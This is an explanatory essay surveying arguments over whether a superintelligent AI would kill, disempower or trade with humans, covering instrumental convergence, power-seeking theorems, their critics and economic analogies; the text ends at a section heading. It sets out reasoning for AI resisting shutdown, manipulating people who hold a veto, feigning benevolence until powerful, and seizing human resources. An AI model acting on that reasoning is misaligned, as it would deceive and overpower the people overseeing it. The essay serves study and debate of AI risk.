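# Would a sufficiently capable AGI treat humans as a problem to be solved? The arguments, and the analogies with evolution and displaced species

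## What the question asks and where it came from

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that if a machine far more capable than people had a goal that conflicted with human survival, it would remove humans or let them die out, much as humans have displaced other species. Others think such a machine would have no reason to do so, or would lose less by leaving people alone. The dispute predates the electronic computer. It draws on philosophy, economics, biology and, more recently, tests of real AI systems.

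Suppose engineers give an AI system the single goal of proving or refuting the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The system outperforms every human scientist, engineer and strategist. It calculates that more computers would improve its chances, but computers take electricity, land and metal that people already use for other things. The engineers can also cut the power, and they probably will once the system's demand starts to black out a city. A plan that takes away both people's resources and their ability to cut the power therefore has a better chance of settling the conjecture than a plan that leaves them with both, and a system that ranks plans only by that chance would choose it.

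The goal in this example comes from Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The example does not require the machine to malfunction or misread its instructions.

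### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires an AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

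Most of the arguments concern superintelligence, although people often ask the question about AGI. People usually treat the two together because the step from one to the other might be short. Muehlhauser and Bostrom described two ways this could happen. If the software for general intelligence arrives late, after decades of growth in computing power, there will be enough cheap hardware to run a great many copies at once, and AIs could soon outnumber humans. An AI as good as its makers at designing AI could also improve itself repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next. Neither route is certain, but a reader who rejects both can still accept the rest of the argument on a slower timetable.

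An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In the example, the proof is the final goal, while the computers, the electricity and staying switched on are instrumental. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, and much of the case for danger depends on it.

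A misaligned AI is a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It need not be hostile, and it can be harmless. For example, a chatbot geared toward long answers rather than useful ones is misaligned. The claim examined here also requires the AI to have a goal that conflicts with human survival and enough capability to win that conflict.

### Two ways of being a problem

People could threaten such a system by switching it off, altering its goals, or building a competing superintelligence. They could also get in its way just by occupying land and using energy and matter that it could put to other uses.

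Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that a machine would want the resources people live on, recognise that people would object, and so count them as "a threat to be mitigated however possible." But people could threaten even a machine that needs few resources, because it would fail at its task if someone cut the power halfway through. People might also build a rival. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart for materials sounds much easier than watching all of them closely enough to stop every attempt to build a competing superintelligence.

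The distinction matters because different facts would remove each motive. An AI that had disarmed people or moved out of their reach would no longer face a threat from them, so killing them would not make it any safer. The resource motive would remain even if people were helpless. Its strength depends on how many of the resources the AI wants are in human hands and how hard it is to work around people. Soares claims in his footnote that killing takes less effort than surveillance, but nobody has been able to measure the effort either would take for the kind of machine he is discussing.

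Neither motive involves hatred. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismissed as science fiction the "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status as a primate might. They thought the danger was that human survival requires scarce resources. A superintelligence with robots might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and if another use of that energy served its goals better than keeping people alive, people would probably die.

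### Four outcomes

Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence does come to dominate. At least four things could then happen to people:

- The AI sets out to kill them, because they might interfere or because it wants what they have.
- They die as a side effect. The AI covers farmland with solar panels, say, or heats the planet with its industry, and takes no account of who lives there.
- They live, but without any say over what happens next. The permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future is disempowerment, and it can come with comfort or with misery.
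- The AI leaves them alone or looks after them. This might take only a small regard for humans, meaning a preference for their survival strong enough that the AI would give up a tiny share of its resources for it.

The last two can overlap, since a population that is well cared for may have no power. The first two are also hard to tell apart in practice, but the distinction matters for the argument. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne note in *AI Safety* that an AI could destroy humanity intentionally or accidentally, and it could do so accidentally without regarding people as a problem.

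Writers who agree that AI might take over disagree widely about what would follow. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a large fraction of people to die in a takeover by misaligned AIs but thinks extinction is unlikely. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he doubts that moderate disagreement here should change what anyone does, because the case for preventing a takeover is much the same whether a quarter of humanity would die or nine tenths. A commenter under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. These estimates are judgements made without statistical data.

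The question therefore combines three claims. The first is that humanity's future would depend on the AI's goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom illustrate this with visiting extraterrestrials whose technology is so far beyond ours that everything would depend on their goals. The second is that people would lose control. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a danger of an AI race, distinct from war and from being overtaken by a rival state, and say it "could endanger our very survival". The third is that people would die. Humanity could depend on the AI's goals without losing control, if those goals include deference to people, and people could lose control without dying. Yet people often cite evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

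### From Butler to the present

The idea began with a comparison between species in Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler proposed that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and Butler expected the machines to treat them kindly, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He allowed that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He closed by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how much of the letter is satire. Its reasoning is still useful because it ties human survival to the work people do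 for machines, and later writers mostly assume that machines will stop needing that work.

Alan Turing, the mathematician and a founder of computer science, returned to the subject in *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk on BBC radio. He asked where people would be if machines came to think better than they did. Even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to being superseded by the pig or the rat, except that it might happen within a thousand years instead of several million. In another talk from about that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he expected machines to take control at some stage and mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which had reworked the letter of 1863. In these passages Turing worried that people would lose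 control and standing, but he did not predict that machines would kill anyone.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. The result would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints, he wrote that people would not need to invent anything after it, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," a condition that work on alignment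 now tries to meet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI, wrote the most quoted sentence on the subject. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People usually quote the line without its context. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that already had molecular nanotechnology and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, which he said would be fatal unless the AI considered the effect on living things when making its choices. His conclusion is about an extremely powerful agent and gives no reason to expect the same of a weaker one.

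Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these remarks into a connected argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reduces it to a few premises. A superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth under its control. Its abilities would not determine its final goals, but whatever those goals were, it would probably want as many physical resources as possible. A plausible default outcome is then "existential catastrophe", which the outline equates with the extinction of human civilisation. The usual definition is broader and includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, even if everyone lives. Readers who miss this difference can mistake an argument that humans would lose power for an argument that they would die.

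Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shifted the emphasis to engineering. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, he blamed the standard practice of building machines that pursue a fixed objective, since nobody can write down everything that people care about. Such a machine would resist being switched off only because it would otherwise fail at its objective. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that it might understand perfectly well, but if its objective leaves out what people value, it would not treat harm to them as a problem. This reply is an argument against the idea that understanding alone would protect people. It does not settle whether engineers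 will build machines with such objectives, a practice Russell wanted them to stop.

The bluntest version of the forecast is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) similarly argues, at shorter length, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The condition about present techniques matters, because MIRI also holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. By September 2026, some employees of the leading AI companies were also publicly warning of human extinction. Over a century and a half, the forecast had worsened from domestication to extinction, though no one had observed a superintelligence.

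### What could count as evidence

No one can test this question directly, because no existing system is far more capable than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a full test of what such a system would do to people might kill everyone. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls superhuman AGI "in a real sense unprecedented". People who want a starting estimate therefore use reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the one they are trying to forecast, or looser analogies.

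Deductive arguments can show what follows from certain goals and abilities, but the premises about what engineers will build need separate support. Economic models can compare what an AI would gain by killing people, trading with them or ignoring them, but their results depend on the costs the modeller assumes. The history of great apes and other animals under human dominance provides evidence from real events, but it differs from the AI case in at least one large respect, which Muehlhauser and Bostrom themselves point out: unlike gorillas, people will create their successors and may be able to influence their successors' goals. Evolutionary theory explains which traits spread under competition, but it applies to AI only as far as the training and sale of AI systems resemble natural selection.

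Experiments on current models, and incidents in which AI agents have caused damage, involve real machines, but these are weaker than the ones in the argument, and experimenters often have to invent the test situations. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because being destroyed would prevent it from achieving its goals. If they are right, a clean laboratory record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But the warning also makes their position harder to refute, since both good and bad behaviour then fit it, and a sceptic can fairly ask what observation would count against it. Surveys of experts and the public measure how worried people are, but respondents have only this same indirect evidence to go on.

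## The argument that most goals give an AI reason to remove humans

The machine in the Riemann example has one unusual goal. On the general argument, almost any other goal would lead to the same result. The usual steps are these:

1. A system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, a system does better if it stays in operation and has more resources.
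3. People can switch the system off, change its goals or build a rival, and they hold resources that it could use.
4. A capable enough system could remove people at little cost to itself.
5. A capable enough system would therefore remove people, unless its goals happened to give it a reason to spare them.

Bostrom named the opening premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two axes at right angles. A superintelligence could want only to calculate more digits of pi. The premise about survival and resources is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of convergent goals also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better and developing technology. He built on the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to copy itself onto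 other machines unless its designers took special care to prevent it.

Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals engineers are likely to produce. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that training a system for a task might well make it want to do that task rather than any of the countless alternatives. MIRI addresses the question of which goals are likely with a separate premise that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong ones.

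The argument has a second gap just before its conclusion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) presents Joe Carlsmith's version as ending with the disempowerment of humanity. To conclude that the AI would kill people, the argument also needs a reason why removing them would suit the AI better than controlling them or working around them.

### Why indifference would not protect people

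One might expect an AI that cared nothing for people to ignore them. Soares wrote his post to explain why it would not.

Living things store energy, and a machine could burn them for fuel. Soares estimated from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere would yield about ten times the energy that the same area would collect from sunlight in a day. Extra energy early on would let the machine think or build faster, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. Soares argues that the machine would not have to choose between the energy on the Earth's surface and the far larger supply in space. If it is wholly indifferent, it will harvest anything that yields more energy than harvesting it uses. People would die even if it used only the Sun, because the Earth would freeze once the machine had enclosed the Sun or taken it apart.

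If Soares's figure is right, burning every living thing would save an AI only about ten days of collecting sunlight on the same ground. That is enough reason to kill us for an AI that gives humans no weight, but probably not for one that cares about them even slightly. Soares accepts that such an AI might spare us, but he thinks getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

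His other reason is that people might build a rival AI. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, develops this point. A rival might destroy the first AI or force it to share the universe's resources. The first AI does not control when people will finish the rival, so a young system might have to act before it was ready.

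This motive would be strongest while the AI was still weak, so an early attack might fail and warn people. The motive would also fade once the AI had taken over the chip factories and data centres that a rival would need, so it is a stronger reason to disarm people than to exterminate them.

### Human override as a cost

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026) treats people's ability to overrule an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. Suppose, for illustration, that full success at a goal is worth 100 units and that there is a 10% chance that people will cancel the goal before the system achieves any of it. The expected value is then 90, whether the units measure paperclips, proofs or cured patients. Halving the chance of cancellation would add 5 units, so a system that maximises expected value would do it if it lost less than 5 units in the process.

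Clark says this holds only if the AI regards its goal as settled, does not expect human intervention to correct mistakes in the goal or in its own work, and could achieve the goal without the continued welfare of the people who hold the veto. An AI that was unsure what it ought to do could reach the opposite conclusion, because a person reaching for the off switch would give it useful information. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how many real systems would regard their goals as settled.

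Even when the conditions hold, killing people is only one way to reduce the risk that they intervene. The AI could also comply with their wishes so that they never want to, make itself indispensable, or influence the people who would make the decision. Clark's argument does not show which it would choose, since that depends on the drawbacks of each option.

An AI that aimed at human welfare would have no reason to kill people, since that would destroy what it values, but it might still arrange matters so that nobody ever used the veto. If a thousand people could overrule a system that gave equal weight to eight billion, the welfare of those thousand would make up one part in eight million of the total. Manipulating them would therefore barely reduce the total, provided that the harm stayed with them and the system placed no value on their oversight. This is an argument that people could lose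 control to a benevolent machine. Clark also concedes that it gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so is not a prediction of what any system would do.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

A better-known result does not assume a particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what ideal agents would do across the range of goals they might have. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. They defined a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible assignments of reward.

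A hypothetical machine has two buttons. "Off" leads to one end state, permanent shutdown. "On" lets the machine choose among three other end states, A, B and C. It cares only about which end state it reaches. We don't know how much it values each of the four, so we treat the values as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the one it values most, so the machine will press "on" in three cases out of four.

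The two buttons also differ in power, in the theorem's sense. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the machine can expect 1/2 from shutdown and 3/4 from the junction, because the largest of three draws averages 3/4.

The three-in-four result does not depend on the exact distribution. Any four different values, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18. The theorem generalises this count. If relabelling the states would turn the futures available after one action into a subset of those available after another, then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements of any set of goals favour the action with more futures as favour the other. Shutdown tends to lose such comparisons because it leads only to itself.

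Two small changes to the example would each make "on" and "off" equally likely to be the better button. The first is to have chance, rather than the machine, pick between A, B and C, which evens the odds as long as high and low values are equally likely. The second is to have the machine care only about the very next state. It then compares shutdown with the junction itself, and either could be better. The tendency to stay on therefore depends on the machine looking ahead and expecting to make the later choice itself.

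The example doesn't mention people, and A, B and C could be three ways of running a public library. The theorem shows that most goals favour keeping options open, but not that doing so hurts anyone. Turner and colleagues say they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. They do conjecture, in a passage Thorstad quotes, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but the proof does not cover this.

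The theorem also concerns agents that act perfectly on their goals, which trained systems do not. Clark describes a later result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) that considers only goals compatible with an agent's training. They argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is closer to how engineers make AI, but it is still mathematical, and they did not test it on a real system.

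Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached similar conclusions with fewer assumptions about goals and environments. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. An agent that no longer exists has only one prospect, which is whatever happens without it. An agent that survives could usually get the same prospect by doing nothing, and it has other options too, so survival nearly always gives it more power.

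But one person's power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so that each has complete power over the pizza. People have to compete for power only when they want different things and will not give way. Humans and a misaligned AI might be in that position, but that requires a separate argument.

### How far an AI would go

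Thorstad's main complaint is that discussions of instrumental convergence slide between claims of very different strength. He distinguishes three:

- Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

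An argument for catastrophe needs the strongest of these, but he thinks most of the support is for the weakest. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he knew he would get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that an AI would disempower humanity has to show that the AI would care too little about the consequences to be deterred by them.

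The example works well against anyone who assumes that an agent will do something just because it would be useful. It is less reassuring about AI, since an AI might lack the values that stop Thorstad. He would answer that its makers would probably give it some of those values, and that the argument requires more than a small error in them. To pose this kind of threat, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that this weight made no difference. The examples of misalignment that researchers usually cite, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys instead of opening chests, come from simple systems and are not that severe.

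In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for something to promote a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, read him as arguing that the answer must involve a comparison, and that extreme amounts of power do not generally promote a goal better than moderate amounts. On this view, an AI that could achieve its goal with a few data centres would have no reason to take over the world.

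Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. Unlike "have fun tonight", "maximise pleasure" has no natural stopping point. More power is nearly always better for open-ended goals like this, and they think developers have strong incentives to build systems that have them. They also doubt that an AI would forgo seeking power just because it had a more direct way to reach its goal, just as many people exercise even though they need water more urgently. And they argue that disempowering humanity would be easy for a sufficiently superior AI, so the AI would give up little by doing it.

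Gallow rejects the assumption about cost. He points out that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the cost would be low is already assuming something about the AI's desires. This is partly right, since an AI might dislike harming people or resent the interruption to its work. But part of the cost is the time, energy and risk of failure in a takeover, and greater ability would presumably reduce those for most goals.

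Both sides also appeal to human nature. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, following Carlsmith, find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Thorstad believes most people find world domination unappealing. Neither side offers data, and it is unclear how much we could infer about machines from what people want.

### What random goals can and cannot predict

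The theorem works by counting goals, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from such a count about what a real system will do. He describes Dreamland, a place where an AI can move freely between many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but which it can never leave. If nine Dreamland states replace the single shutdown state in the toy case, the machine's favourite state is in Dreamland nine times out of twelve. By the same reasoning, the machine will usually choose to enter Dreamland.

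If this prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But an intelligent machine might see that all nine states are much the same, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to begin with. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second view. The three-in-four result therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the future, and on treating each part as equally likely to appeal to the machine.

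He makes a related argument about his own values, which could be swapped around so that he liked robbing old ladies and hated helping them across the road. There are also many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her. It does not follow that he was lucky to turn out as he did, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random. He expects that training would likewise not pick a superintelligence's values at random, given a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonable training data. This is persuasive against the theorem alone, but the dispute is then about how well training works, which the theorem does not address.

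Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds less convergence than Bostrom claimed. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws its desires at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one for Sia. If the choice is between calculating pi and pausing to dismantle humanity, Sia might care about the pause itself. Seeking resources also doesn't help with every goal. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, conquering the world first would delay the milk.

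Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, more likely in many decisions to keep its present desires, and more likely to choose actions that allow further choices later. The third bias is the effect in the toy case. Gallow's own example is a machine that can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow. Most randomly drawn desires favour waiting, because today's prize is unlikely to be the best of all the prizes.

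A bias towards more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which a surviving Sia faces the same choice again. Only roulette can lead to further decisions, so random desires favour playing it. The case is rather artificial, since staying alive normally leaves an agent with more choices and death always leaves it with none, but it shows that which option the bias favours depends on how the decision is structured. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that Gallow focuses mostly on single choices, whereas dangerous behaviour would unfold over many steps. They also think that his brief treatment of longer sequences does not contradict instrumental convergence.

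Rhys Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards keeping desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. One reply in the discussion of their paper is that people will probably build AIs that prefer to keep their goals anyway, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't.

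Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the prediction of catastrophe. He compares them to people's preference for round numbers. Someone who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, exterminating humanity could be more likely than some alternatives and still be improbable.

His own mathematics gives less reason for reassurance than this suggests. He proves that in a single choice among three actions, random desires will favour any given one at least a quarter of the time. If one of the three were to exterminate humanity, that would be an unacceptable risk. The guaranteed minimum falls quickly as the number of actions grows, and a real AI would have a great many, so the calculation gives no usable estimate of the danger. But it does show that an outcome can be no more likely than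 its alternatives and still be too likely to dismiss. Tarsney makes a similar point about power-seeking, saying that even odds of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

Tarsney also explains why no measure of power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster will rule out the disaster. An agent that cares only about a single prize will choose the second option, which raises its chance of getting the prize to 1/2, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3. Neither option gives more power in general, so the agent's choice can't be predicted without knowing something about its goals.

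This uncertainty shrinks as the available power grows. An agent with nearly absolute power could have both kinds of influence and everything else too. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most useful for predicting the behavior of an AI that has a good chance of dominating the world, unless its prospects are already very good or it would lose a great deal by trying. It may be of little use in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope to dominate and trying is dangerous. The argument is therefore strongest for a single superintelligence far ahead of everyone, the case Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind, and much weaker for an AGI that is only as capable as people.

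### The frame problem

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel rejects the opening premise, denying that intelligence and values can be separated in the real world. Any action has countless possible consequences, and an agent has to work out which of them matter, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Values let people ignore nearly everything and attend to the little that is relevant. Without them, he argues, an intelligence would face more combinations than any physical computer could examine.

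Even buying a product involves price, safety, reliability, looks and many other criteria, and nobody can say exactly how to weigh them. Heylighen concludes that no machine could compute a realistic utility function, meaning a complete numerical ranking of outcomes. If so, the single-minded maximiser in the standard argument cannot exist, and the argument gives no reason to expect an AI to seize resources. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid the problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He says they have no drive of their own and take their goals from their users.

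He is probably right that no agent could calculate the best action in a world this complicated, but for the argument about removing people to work, a machine would need only a rough sense of which plans worked. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, steered reliably towards checkmate even though it could not examine every possible game. Some humans have also pursued power with great success without being able to compute a complete utility function.

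Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply similarly to the idea that an AGI might be a bundle of habits rather than a consistent maximiser. If training selects habits because they are useful, some could be habits of gaining power. They also expect any system that deserves the name AGI to be able to plan, and so to be able to work out that resources are useful.

Taking goals from users does not remove the difficulty either. Tarsney describes agents built around a language model, in which a person supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Such an agent can pursue the user's objective for a long time. Heylighen's stronger point is that the model brings a great deal of human judgement to the task. He and his opponents mainly disagree about whether that judgement governs what the model does or is only part of what it knows.

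### Persistence and moral understanding

Holden Karnofsky's blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes) gives defenders of the argument a reason to expect persistent goals without assuming that goals are drawn at random. Developers train AI by trial and error, and they want it to do increasingly ambitious things. He imagines one team using AI to build a hugely successful snack company, and another pushing its AI to be even more aggressive, with better marketing and more addictive snacks. This training rewards a system for finding whatever gets the result, more than for repeating a fixed procedure. A system that gives up at the first obstacle will score badly on a task that takes months.

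Karnofsky says an AI has an "aim" when it makes choices and plans that lead towards a particular state of the world, as Deep Blue did with checkmate. An assistant with a web browser, asked to buy a good television at a good price, could negotiate honestly, deceive the seller or break into the shop's computers. If dishonest methods work and nobody notices, training may strengthen them. Karnofsky also argues that control over the world would help with almost any aim, so a powerful enough system with an ambitious and unintended aim would be dangerous.

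This makes the premise about survival and resources more plausible for the AI that companies want to build. A system has to stay in operation to finish a long task, and most long tasks go better with more money and computing power. But a system can be persistent without being ruthless, just as a good employee can work on a project for years without stealing from anyone. Karnofsky's conclusion that disaster is likely also holds only on the assumption that developers take no specific measures against the problem, which he describes as a starting point and means to relax later.

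Thorstad thinks that moral understanding will restrain capable systems. He discusses Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test its drugs sooner. When Thorstad suggested this to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, it refused and replied that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He infers that such models understand instructions well enough to avoid disastrous readings of them.

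The exchange is good evidence against a crude version of the worry, in which a superintelligence kills people because it misunderstood what they asked for. It is weaker evidence against the possibility Russell raises in his answer to Brooks, of a machine that understands the harm but has other goals. A con artist, for example, knows that fraud is wrong, and knowing what his victims think of it helps him deceive them.

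Thorstad could fairly respond that developers train language models to act on moral considerations as well as recite them, and that a model that refuses in conversation may also refuse in practice. Yet, as he accepts, a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would hide it, and would have given the same answer about the tumours. To tell such a system from one that would refuse in practice, researchers need tests in which a model has something to gain from doing harm and a real opportunity to do it.

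## Whether a stronger AI would gain more by trading with humans or leaving them alive

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if they were worth more to it alive than dead. The usual objection is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, took this objection literally and worked out what ants might want in exchange if we did trade with them.

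A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises this to $5 to give the ants a reason to stop foraging. Judging by how fast a colony of meat ants strips a carcass, she guesses that a million ants could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor every day, probably for less than a human cleaner would charge. They would have a bigger advantage over human cleaners inside pipes or on the outsides of tall buildings. People can't get this work by force, because force only lets them kill the ants and take their dirt.

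Grace concludes that ants have plenty to offer and that trade fails because people can't talk to them. People can't offer a colony a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the kitchen, and ants may lack the memory to keep such a bargain. An AI could talk to people, and they could make a simple deal without sharing all of the AI's concepts. Even a creature with no useful skills can sometimes get something in return for moving out of the way.

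This removes one reason for thinking that trade would be impossible, but people might still have nothing to sell. Grace herself points out that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people do. She wonders whether AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with us.

Bees are a better precedent for the hope that humans could survive by being useful. As *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out, humans could eradicate bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. So a far weaker group can survive, at least while it does a job that the stronger group can't do with fewer resources.

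In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock says people already do such jobs for AI. They build its data centres, power stations and chip factories, mine its rare earths, and cost very little. He also thinks machines would prefer the cold vacuum of space to a wet planet, but as Soares argued, that wouldn't protect people from an AI that could use both. Stock also describes how an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to. It would wait a century while people built robots that could do every human job and came to rely on it for transport, power and commerce, then switch itself off. People would be useful to it for most of that century, until the robots could replace them.

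Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. He argues that an AI would trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He gives the example of cows, which people keep because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The number of cows might collapse once laboratories can grow meat. The argument doesn't really depend on using people's atoms, which are easy to find elsewhere. It works just as well if the AI can use a person's share of farmland and energy to run a machine that does more than the person. Even while cows are useful, their usefulness protects the herd much better than it protects any individual cow.

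### What comparative advantage guarantees

According to the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

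Suppose Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia has to work 26 hours without trade and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia can make 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, Sylvania can make 45 hotdogs, and they can swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia then works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both save time even though Sylvania is slower at both jobs.

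The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it doesn't show whether a country would gain more by taking the other's land. Suppose a person's work is worth 6 units a day to an AI, but the AI could produce 10 units a day with the land and energy that keep the person alive. Trading with the person is better for the AI than ignoring them, but taking the land would gain it 4 more units than trading, even after losing the worker. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European settlement of the Americas: Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but the land could have been worth more to them than the trade.

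Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. A horse could pull a cart as well as before, so its work was still worth something. But if the work brings in $5 a day and the hay and stabling cost $8, the owner loses $3 a day by keeping the horse. The population can then shrink without anyone setting out to destroy it, if owners stop replacing the horses that die. Soares says horses remain because some people like having them around.

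Unlike horses, people own land, houses and companies, and could live on rent and dividends after their wages had fallen below the cost of food. This would protect them if the AI respected their property. An AI with no regard for people would need some other reason to respect it, and economic models of the problem start from this point.

### When it pays to tax people instead of robbing them

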